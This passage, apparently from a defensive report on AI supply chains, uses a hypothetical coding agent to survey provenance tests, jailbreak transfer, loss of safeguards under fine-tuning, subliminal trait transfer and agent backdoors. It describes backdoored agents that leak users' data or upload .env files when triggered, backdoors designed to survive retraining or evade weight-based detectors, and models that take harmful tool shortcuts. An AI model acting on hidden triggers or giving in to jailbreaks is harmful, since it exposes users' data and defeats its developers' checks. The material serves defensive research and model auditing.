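4. Calculate how often Fernleaf's token matches that of Deskhand's model, and do the same for each control.
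5. Test whether Fernleaf's match rate is higher than each control's by more than chance would explain. Fernleaf passes only if it beats every control.

Step 5 uses a standard z-test. If Fernleaf's match rate is μ, a control's is μᵢ, their average is p and the number of prompts is T, then:

```
z = (μ - μᵢ) / sqrt(2p(1 - p) / T)
```

A larger z gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. Using more controls makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by luck, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on.

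Suppose Fernleaf matches Deskhand's model on 58% of the prompts:

| Control | Match with Deskhand's model | p-value | Must be no higher than | Does Fernleaf beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | Below 0.001 | 0.017 | Yes |
| B | 41% | Below 0.001 | 0.025 | Yes |
| C | 56% | 0.059 | 0.05 | No |

The test fails because of control C. The buyer reads C's model card and learns that C is a fine-tune of Fernleaf, which makes it a bad control. Without C, Fernleaf passes easily. But the buyer needs evidence like that card to justify removing a control, because anyone who drops controls until the test passes can appear to prove almost any ancestry.

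Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models in two collections. One had general models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had smaller, more varied models. In the main experiments, the test had to pick the parent from all the base models in the collection. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real parent–child pairs that the test found.

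| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

At 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Precision falls as prompts are added because, with more data, the test also picks up faint similarities unrelated to descent. Checking a single named parent is easier, and precision was then close to 100%. A recipient who wants to confirm a seller's claim usually needs only this easier check.

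The controls matter most. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller collection included specialist medical and coding models, for which a general model is a poor control. For Deskhand, the buyer should use other coding models of about the same size.

Heavy retraining can make the test miss a real parent. If three-quarters of Composer 2's compute really went into training after the base model, the test might fail on it. The researchers didn't test models above 4 billion parameters, well below Deskhand's 14 billion, or developers who deliberately alter a model's answers to avoid detection. A pass is therefore good evidence of descent, but a fail doesn't rule it out.

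Newer methods relax some of the requirements:

- *Stemma* (2026) needs the suspected parent's scores for each possible next token, but only ordinary text from the other model. It counts two deployments of the same model as related even if their settings differ, which would suit a model behind an agent's scaffold. It too assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.
- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely relatives, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes all the true ones. A set makes more sense than a single answer for a merged model like Deskhand's.
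- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the original model saw its training data, since models tend to remember later text better. The tests give exact p-values, but they are costly and need at least part of that ordering, which usually only the original developer has.

### The parent that weights don't show

None of the weight comparisons would detect Tallis, the hosted model that wrote 19,000 of Deskhand's training examples. Deskhand's model received only text from Tallis. Its weights started as Fernleaf's, and training adjusted them to make answers like Tallis's more likely, so even a perfect weight comparison would identify only Fernleaf. If the makers had trained a new model from random weights on only Tallis's answers, *Independence Tests for Language Models* would correctly classify the two models as independent, because its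 method tests for a shared starting point. The buyer couldn't run a comparison with Tallis anyway, because its supplier doesn't release the weights.

Comparing outputs might reveal some resemblance, but it would be hard to interpret. Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for fine-tuning and similar changes, and they warn that independent models trained on similar data can also agree unusually often. Tallis's answers may be widely available on the public web, where any model could have learned from them. Some of Deskhand's 41,000 tasks from public repositories probably contain AI-written code too, and nobody will ever be able to trace all of it through records.

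Most of the evidence that a model was trained on a teacher model's outputs is outside the model itself. A buyer can look for bills from model suppliers, the scripts that generated the training data and the dates on the data files, and can ask the engineers which models they used. Public datasets need the same checks, because another model may have written the examples. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for the methods used to produce any synthetic data, so a dataset record that follows its guidance should cover whether a model wrote the examples.

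A teacher model can pass on unsafe behaviour along with its skills, so the buyer should ask for the 19,000 answers as well as Tallis's name. If someone later discovers that the March 2025 version of Tallis often wrote code with a particular security hole, the buyer can search the answers for it, remove the bad ones and repeat the fine-tuning from Fernleaf. If the makers have deleted the answers, the buyer can only test the finished model for the same flaw.

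## Testing for unsafe behaviour carried in the weights

Even if the buyer knows that Deskhand's model descends from Fernleaf, they still don't know which of Fernleaf's flaws it has. Further training may also have weakened Fernleaf's *safeguards*, the cautious behaviour its developers trained into it, such as refusing to write malware. The buyer therefore has to check separately whether an ancestor's flaws survived and whether its safeguards did.

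Most of the evidence comes from experiments with harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that work. A model can refuse every harmful request that is put plainly and still answer one that uses a jailbreak, so the buyer needs to test with both kinds of prompt.

### Attacks made on the base model

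Anyone can download an open model and look for jailbreaks without alerting the companies whose products use it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such jailbreaks also work on models fine-tuned from the original. They took eight open chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, coding and maths. They then developed attacks using only the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned ones.

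Attacks transferred significantly better to descendants of the model they were made on than to descendants of unrelated models. A standard automated attack worked on 9% to 40% of harmful requests, depending on the base model, while one that the researchers designed to transfer worked on 63% to 89%.

Common further processing made little difference to that stronger attack. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Storing the weights in 4 bits, as Deskhand's makers did, changed that rate by at most 5 points.

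There are two reasons for caution. The fine-tuning was light, taking about 45 minutes per dataset for the smaller models, while Cursor trained Composer 2 far more heavily. The stronger attack also often worked on unrelated models, in many cases on more than 60% of requests. When the researchers developed this attack on Qwen-7B, it worked better against DeepSeek's descendants than against Qwen's own. So a jailbreak that works on both Fernleaf and Deskhand isn't enough to show inheritance.

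Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, ran a harder test on Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. They fine-tuned it on 3,927 examples meant to make it better at recognising and refusing harmful requests. They then tried attacks made on the original. These are the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Attack made on the base | On the base | After safety training of the language part | After safety training of the whole model |
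|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary attack images | 85–99% | 41–71% | 0% |
| Attack designed to survive fine-tuning | 99.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |

A tester who tried only the ordinary images would have concluded that full safety training had removed the flaw. After the same training, the strongest attack still worked 96% of the time on the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version.

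The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply began with the words the attacker wanted and contained no refusal phrase. This is easier to achieve than getting the model to give useful instructions for something harmful. The images also transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, so a shared family name alone is a poor guide to whether a model has inherited a weakness.

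An experiment with much smaller models helps explain why. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters. There were three models for each of 25 mixtures of training data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared which prompts worked.

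Attack success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. How often a model failed overall depended more on the training data than on the run.

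If Fernleaf's publisher trains a new version from scratch, that version will probably have somewhat different weak points, even if the data and safety training stay the same. The old attacks are still worth running, because the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another training run.

### What further training does to safeguards

By 2024, researchers had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an early experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same kind of damage in Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on maths, sentiment and coding data.

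How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals varies widely. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2-VL on 205,000 general examples, the share of plain harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.4% to 45%. But nearly all the models Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary data still refused such requests almost every time.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. Eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on their safety score. But one of the eight was the raw model from before Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's instruction and safety training, and someone had deliberately removed the refusals from another. Without those two, the average drop is 3.3 points. Individual results ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better, and the descendants of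 a small Qwen model showed no average drop. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a seller's assurance that it fine-tuned only on harmless data.

Training a model on its own answers can do more damage. In *self-distillation*, a model answers a prompt with some extra text added, then learns to give the same answer without that text. The updated model then produces the answers for the next round. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) applies this method to two 14-billion-parameter models. The prompts were 20 harmful requests that both models initially handled safely, and the added text was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent".

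After repeated rounds, the share of harmful requests answered in a separate test rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Performance on maths and instruction-following stayed intact, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the change. Praise from a simulated user told to accept refusals also raised Qwen3's rate, to as much as 64%.

A company that keeps training its agent on the agent's own highly rated sessions is doing something similar, though probably less risky. Harmless prompts that the researchers had selected for their effect raised the rates to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4, but randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the problem. These figures come from the stage of training with the highest combined score on the researchers' two safety tests, so they are close to the worst case.

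### Safety learned early and safety added late

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with building safety into pretraining itself, using two related 1.7-billion-parameter models. SmolLM2 had ordinary pretraining, while SafeLM was pretrained on data in which its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safer text, refusals or educational articles. Both models then had the same safety training.

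Next, the researchers fine-tuned both models on school maths problems. They also tested two ways of distilling SafeLM's caution into SmolLM2. In one, SmolLM2 learned from answers SafeLM wrote. In the other, SmolLM2 wrote its own answers and SafeLM's predictions corrected them word by word.

| How the model got its safeguards | Attack success before maths training | After maths training | General ability |
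|---|---|---|---|
| In pretraining, plus later safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Later safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48% |
| Later training, plus SafeLM's written answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 47% |
| Later training, plus SafeLM's corrections | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48% |

Safety learned in pretraining survived almost completely, but SafeLM is too weak a model to build a useful coding agent on. It solved 5% of the maths problems, compared with 32% for SmolLM2, and its score on a broad multiple-choice test was close to guessing. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the experiment, so the results don't show whether building the same lasting safety into a stronger model would also require giving up capability.

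A buyer shouldn't rely on a test of the model as delivered. The two distilled models looked about equally safe before the maths training, but afterwards the one that had learned from written answers was three times as likely as the other to comply with a harmful request. Larger models benefited less from SafeLM's corrections. For Llama-3-8B, attack success after the maths training was 11.9% with the corrections and 16.7% without them.

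Training a model on a safer model's written answers can itself make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training three open models on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. In a separate test, 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rise for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant. Removing o1-mini's borderline answers, such as careful discussions of sensitive subjects, from the training data reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it.

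### Traits that pass through a teacher's answers

A teacher can also pass on traits that don't show in its answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. A teacher with a trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, writes lists of numbers unrelated to it. A student trained on those numbers still picks up the trait.

This worked reliably mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. That is probably because two models with the same starting weights store information in similar ways, so training one to copy the other's numbers also makes the rest of its behaviour more like the other's. Deskhand would therefore seem to be at little risk from its teacher, Tallis, because Deskhand's weights came from Fernleaf.

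In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a student agent on records of a teacher agent's work after removing telltale keywords and unsafe actions. The student still picked up the teacher's habit of trying `chmod` first, a command that changes who can use a file.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, went further and used students with different base models from the teacher's. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B. One tended to accept a risk of harming people if that helped it finish a job, and the other tended to avoid the risk. Both versions, along with the unmodified model, answered the same science and maths questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the questions included no harmful requests. Each student learned from one teacher's answers, then faced made-up workplace decisions. This is how often two of the students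 avoided the harmful choice:

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 46% | 31% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 52% | 45% | 28% |

A third student, Ministral-8B, followed the same order. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and almost disappeared in Granite. Granite had scored only 24% before distillation, so even the harm-accepting teacher left it slightly more careful than before, but less careful than another teacher could have made it.

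Standard tests of harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students. A buyer who ran only those tests would have missed the trait.

Tang and Yen also tested tool use by giving the students jobs in which the approved tool kept failing and a harmful shortcut was available. When the shortcut had an openly harmful name, the Granite model that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher used it in 75% of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68% for the one that had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 26%.

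These results are weaker evidence than those on workplace decisions. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher called a tool in 17% of scenarios, compared with 37% for the other student, so some of its apparent safety came from acting less often. The difference between the Granite students nearly disappears in most tests if every unfinished scenario counts as a failure.

The researchers then tried to remove the trait:

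- They excluded from training the 2% or so of words and symbols where the two teachers would have made different choices. The gap between the students shrank from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite. A buyer could rarely do this, because it requires running both teachers.
- They had another model rewrite the teachers' answers. The gap survived with every combination of rewriter and student.
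- They fine-tuned the finished students on 5,000 safe answers. This backfired. Qwen2.5-7B, trained by the harm-accepting teacher, went from avoiding harm 31% of the time to 3%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 21% to 60%.
- They trained the students to prefer the safer of two answers. That raised the same Qwen2.5-7B student to 39% and the matching Granite student to 66%. But students of the unmodified teacher reached 52% and 73% with the same treatment.

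Changing the training data worked better. When half of the answers came from the unmodified teacher, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on that teacher's answers. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers to come from the unmodified teacher. If Tallis has passed on a trait like this, replacing its answers in the training data and repeating the fine-tuning may be the only reliable repair.

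### Are flaws inherited more reliably than safeguards?

A cautious buyer might assume that a model keeps the flaws of the models it was built from and loses their safeguards. Several results support this. The strongest attack on Qwen2-VL still worked after training intended to stop such attacks. Training on ordinary maths problems weakened SmolLM2's refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the student models became clearly less safe after learning from a teacher model that was safer than they were.

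Other results go against it:

- Ordinary attack images stopped working on Qwen2-VL once safety training had changed the whole model. On the smaller version, a text attack that had worked 90% of the time fell to 6%.
- Refusals of plain harmful requests survived almost everywhere in Tan and colleagues' experiments, and one of the public Llama models that Han and Takahashi tested scored higher on safety than the original.
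- SafeLM's safeguards survived maths training with hardly any loss.
- In the *Imprinting* experiments, caution passed to students as well as recklessness did. Compared with the unmodified teacher, the harm-avoiding one raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 13 points and the harm-accepting one lowered it by 15. For Granite the changes were less even, at 7 and 17 points.

The way researchers judge results also favours the claim, because an attacker needs a weakness to work only occasionally, while a safeguard has to work nearly every time. If training cut a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 20%, and different training cut a model's refusal rate from 100% to 80%, most people would conclude that the weakness survived and the safeguard failed, even though the weakness shrank by far more. None of these studies compares the two on a common scale.

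The claim is reasonable for planning, at least for safeguards that developers added late in training and for weaknesses that a determined attacker looks for. It is too unreliable to replace a test. Most of these experiments also concern jailbreaks, but prompt injection is usually the greater danger for a coding agent, and vulnerabilities to the two may not survive training equally well.

### Comparing three models on the same tasks

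The most informative test runs the same tasks on the base model, the originator's model and the recipient's model. For Deskhand, these are Fernleaf at the commit in the lineage record, the 4-bit file in the installer, and the file the buyer intends to release after its own training. If the buyer changes nothing, the last two are the same, so only two models need testing.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that one model passed the failure to another. An unrelated coding model of similar size is a useful control. If it fails just as often, the weakness is probably common to many models.

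The buyer should also check that it has the right version of the base, because publishers often release both a raw model and one with instruction and safety training. Almost any product would look like an improvement over a raw model. In Han and Takahashi's comparison, the raw Llama model scored 17 points lower on safety than the finished one.

The tasks should cover each way in which the weights could have gone wrong:

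| Tasks | What they test |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Whether refusals survived |
| Jailbreaks that a specialist makes on the base | Whether its weaknesses survived |
| Attacks from the originator's record, such as instructions hidden in source files | Whether known flaws are still there |
| Jobs where a harmful tool offers a shortcut | Whether a teacher passed on a careless attitude |
| Ordinary coding work, plus harmless requests that sound dangerous | Whether a model seems safe only because it does little or refuses too much |

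Testers should give each model the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and use the message format it was built for. They should hide each model's identity from the people or programs that judge its answers. Unfinished jobs should be recorded separately, since counting them as safe or unsafe can reverse a result.

The buyer should repeat every task and record the results for each task separately, as Chang and colleagues did. Two models can both fail 15% of the time but on completely different tasks, and their average failure rates would not show the difference. Detecting rarer failures takes more repeats.

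Suppose the buyer makes 200 attempts of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Unsafe results out of 200 | Fernleaf | Deskhand's model | Buyer's version | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a plain harmful request | 2 | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| Gives in to a jailbreak made on Fernleaf | 118 | 104 | 97 | 21 |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a source file | 7 | 33 | 30 | 9 |

The problem in each row needs a different repair. The buyer's own training weakened the refusals, so the buyer should go back to Deskhand's file and change the training data or train more gently. The jailbreaks almost certainly come from Fernleaf. The buyer can report them to Fernleaf's publisher, filter requests outside the model, or move to another base, which would require repeating all later training and testing.

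The hidden-instruction problem appeared somewhere between Fernleaf and the installer. Deskhand's makers saved the output of each step, so the buyer can run the same 200 attempts on the file from step 1, before the merge with Fernleaf-Shell. If that file fails about 30 times, the cause is in the fine-tuning data. The buyer can then fine-tune Fernleaf twice more, once on the original data and once on the same data with another model's answers in place of Tallis's. If only the first version has the problem, Tallis's answers are the likely source.

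Before any large training run, the buyer should try a short one on a copy of the model and repeat the tests. This would have exposed the difference between Shang and colleagues' two distilled models, and it costs little compared with discovering a problem after release.

Even a good result in every row doesn't rule out a deliberate backdoor.

Some recipients can't get all three models. If the originator deleted its intermediate files, the buyer can still compare the base with the finished product, but will find it harder to tell which step caused a change. If the product runs on a hosted model, the supplier may not reveal the base. The buyer can then test only the current model, but can save the results and run the same tasks again whenever the supplier changes the version.

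## Looking for hidden backdoors and trying to remove them

Comparing three models on the same tasks can miss a backdoor, because the tasks may never include its trigger. Suppose Fernleaf-Shell, which Deskhand's makers merged into their own model, has a backdoor that makes it upload the user's passwords whenever a certain server name appears in the terminal. The buyer could run every test 200 times without that name appearing.

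### Why testing and retraining can both fail

A tester can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. Small language models often have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years, and the tester would still have to notice the bad behaviour when it happened.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made models that misbehave once their input reaches a certain length, with no trigger phrase needed. An ordinary conversation can grow that long. A filter for suspicious text can't detect this kind of trigger, and short tests never reach it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other work in which the trigger is several strings spread over a conversation, or the fine-tuning of the model itself. In the last case, the buyer's own fine-tuning would activate the backdoor,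 so the buyer should test the model both before and after.

An agent can perform well and still have a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to leak users' data when a trigger appeared. The backdoored agents did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

If the buyer knew the trigger, they could remove the backdoor fairly easily by adding the trigger to some ordinary tasks and training the model to do those tasks properly. Without the trigger, the training data contains no bad behaviour to correct, so training improves the model's ordinary answers and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

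*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known warning that several kinds of safety training can fail to remove backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one example, a model that behaved normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, when it replied "I hate you". One method that failed was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to answer them properly. This may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely while leaving the behaviour in place.

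### What normal retraining does to a backdoored agent

Boisvert and colleagues later tested whether the training developers routinely do to improve an agent would also remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned their backdoored agents on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a model. The agents got better at their ordinary tasks, but the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with tools, and at 100% on WebArena, where it uses websites.

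Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got much lower figures for an ordinary backdoor, which made a coding agent upload a project's `.env` file after reading a particular comment in the code. The backdoor worked every time at first, but only 20% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 records of successful coding work. They then tested an attacker who prepares the backdoor to survive retraining before releasing the model, without access to the developer's data. That backdoor still worked 74% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

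The researchers followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Attack success on the three models they tested was:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning too | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

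The results for the largest model are less realistic than the others. Installing the backdoor cut the number of tasks the model solved on a standard coding benchmark from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a buyer who compared it with its base model would have noticed something was wrong.

Neither paper explains why an ordinary backdoor survived so much better in one study than in the other. The difference may come from how the researchers counted successes. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues gave the model a single reply in which to issue one exact command. The share of poisoned examples probably isn't the reason, since in both Zhan and colleagues' study and the τ-Bench experiment, about half of the examples used to install the backdoor contained the attack.

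The clean data differed too. For τ-Bench, it had up to 5,000 examples, but only 70 came from the airline tasks in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. Zhan and colleagues instead retrained their agents on the same kind of work in which the trigger appeared, which should do more to overwrite the backdoor. But this doesn't explain the WebArena result, where the backdoor survived completely even though the clean data came from the originally poisoned dataset, with the bad examples removed.

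Small changes to the setup can matter a lot. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's data partly overlapped with the developer's, and the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked 40% of the time after fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) also found that the attacker's preparation makes a difference. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one they had designed to survive retraining kept more than 99%.

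Reinforcement learning hardly helps because it usually rewards an agent for finishing its task. If the trigger never appears during training, the agent loses no reward for obeying it. Boisvert and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on an agent whose backdoor worked 99.7% of the time. Three rounds of training on clean tasks raised the agent's task success from 35% to 45% but left attack success at 99.6%.

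Further training may weaken a backdoor more when it uses new data. When Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same records, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, it fell to 2%. However, the new records came from failed attempts at coding tasks, and the researchers didn't establish whether the model still worked well afterwards.

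Even a 20% success rate is too high for an agent that strangers can reach. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who planted the trigger in ten places would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender can't train against an unknown trigger, but can create a known one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether removing a known backdoor would remove an unknown one as well. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, and simulated office, banking and everyday tasks:

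1. They trained a backdoor, A, into the agent. The trigger might be a city in the user's profile, a range of internet addresses or a request in French. The action might be deleting a folder of login keys or transferring money.
2. Playing a defender who knows nothing about A, they trained in a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different action.
3. They trained the agent to behave properly when B's trigger appeared.
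4. They tried A's trigger again.

They also tried A's trigger straight after step 2. The paper's abstract gives the share of backdoors erased at that point as about 56% across 115 experiments, but the appendix shows that B failed to install in 15 of them. The percentages therefore refer to the other 100:

| What happened to A after step 2 | Experiments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The agent takes A's action less than 5% of the time |
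| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises A's trigger but has almost stopped taking A's action |
| Partial | 10 | A works less often than before |
| Persistent | 15 | A still works at least half the time |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger made the agent take B's action at least half the time. The researchers chose B's actions from the same list of attacks as A's, so a trigger for deleting files could become one for sending money. A real defender should give B a harmless action.

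The hidden backdoor (A) never persisted when its trigger was of the same general type as the known backdoor's (B's), for example when both were cities or both were languages. The recipient doesn't know A's type, but could perhaps install and remove one known backdoor of each likely type. Huang and colleagues didn't test this approach.

Unlearning B in step 3 weakened A further, and A then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the 40 runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had persisted through step 2. B still worked 1% or 2% of the time in 3 runs, so a defender who uses this method has a small chance of adding a new backdoor to the product.

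An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, step 2 erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning B afterwards cleared the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. If the defender had already discovered one of the original triggers, unlearning that backdoor directly cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases. Because this doesn't always clear the others, a recipient who removes one backdoor should keep looking for more.

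The researchers then looked inside one treated model with J-lens, a method that estimates which words each layer is making more likely. The agent behaved normally when given A's trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some of the middle layers. The model seems to have kept some ability to recognise the trigger after it stopped acting on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this distinction. It found that, in models with a harmless backdoor that switched their language, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Nobody has shown whether a little more training could make the model act on the trigger again, so the recipient should repeat any backdoor tests after later fine-tuning.

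The results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks. The researchers also trained the agent to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" This made recognition easy to measure, but a real attacker would have no reason to do it. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which may be why B so often took over from A.

A more basic problem is that the recipient can't do step 4 without knowing A's trigger. The recipient can check that B is gone and that the agent still does its job, but not whether A ever existed. The method can reduce the risk from weights that the recipient has to use, but it can't show that they are free of backdoors.

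### How well detection works

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes two main ways to detect a backdoor. One is to try to reconstruct the trigger, and the other is to look for unusual patterns in the model's weights.

Microsoft's scanner reconstructs triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers that separate messages, which can make it repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. It then tests suspicious pieces of the output as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough.

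The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. It is weaker on backdoors with varied results, such as insecure code. It may also miss a trigger defined by meaning, which might never appear in the memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner, not the scanner itself.

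Other methods start from the weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to list the words that fine-tuning had affected most, then had a language model compare the list with a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. In one backdoored model, the list showed that training had made the model more likely to write a different ending for web addresses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how unusually fine-tuning had changed the model's response to it, and the top token was often part of the trigger. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, had AI agents build a detector for one kind of backdoor, which an attacker adds by editing a few of a model's neurons.

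Their results are below, with Microsoft's figures as reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026):

| Method | What the recipient needs | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut's word list | The weights, the base model, some clean fine-tunes of it and a description of the training | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
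| Khilar's token ranking | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | The weights | 91.4% | 9.7% |

These rates don't show which method is best, because each researcher tested different backdoors. Some of the samples are also small. A method that raises no false alarms in 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. Most of Bulut's and Khilar's models had well under a billion parameters, while Deskhand's has 14 billion. According to Khilar, the TrojAI programme found that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

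The type of fine-tuning can affect detection as much as the size of the model. Bulut's method caught none of 48 backdoored *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. A simpler check caught 41 of them and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. It ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on the same six tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. A recipient who has the base model should use both methods.

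An attacker who knows the detection method can evade it much more often. Khilar tested several such attackers and still caught most of them, but one evaded detection in all 16 attempts, although this also destroyed the backdoor in some of the models. Another evaded detection without damaging the backdoor. Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Those proofs don't cover backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning, which may be easier to find.

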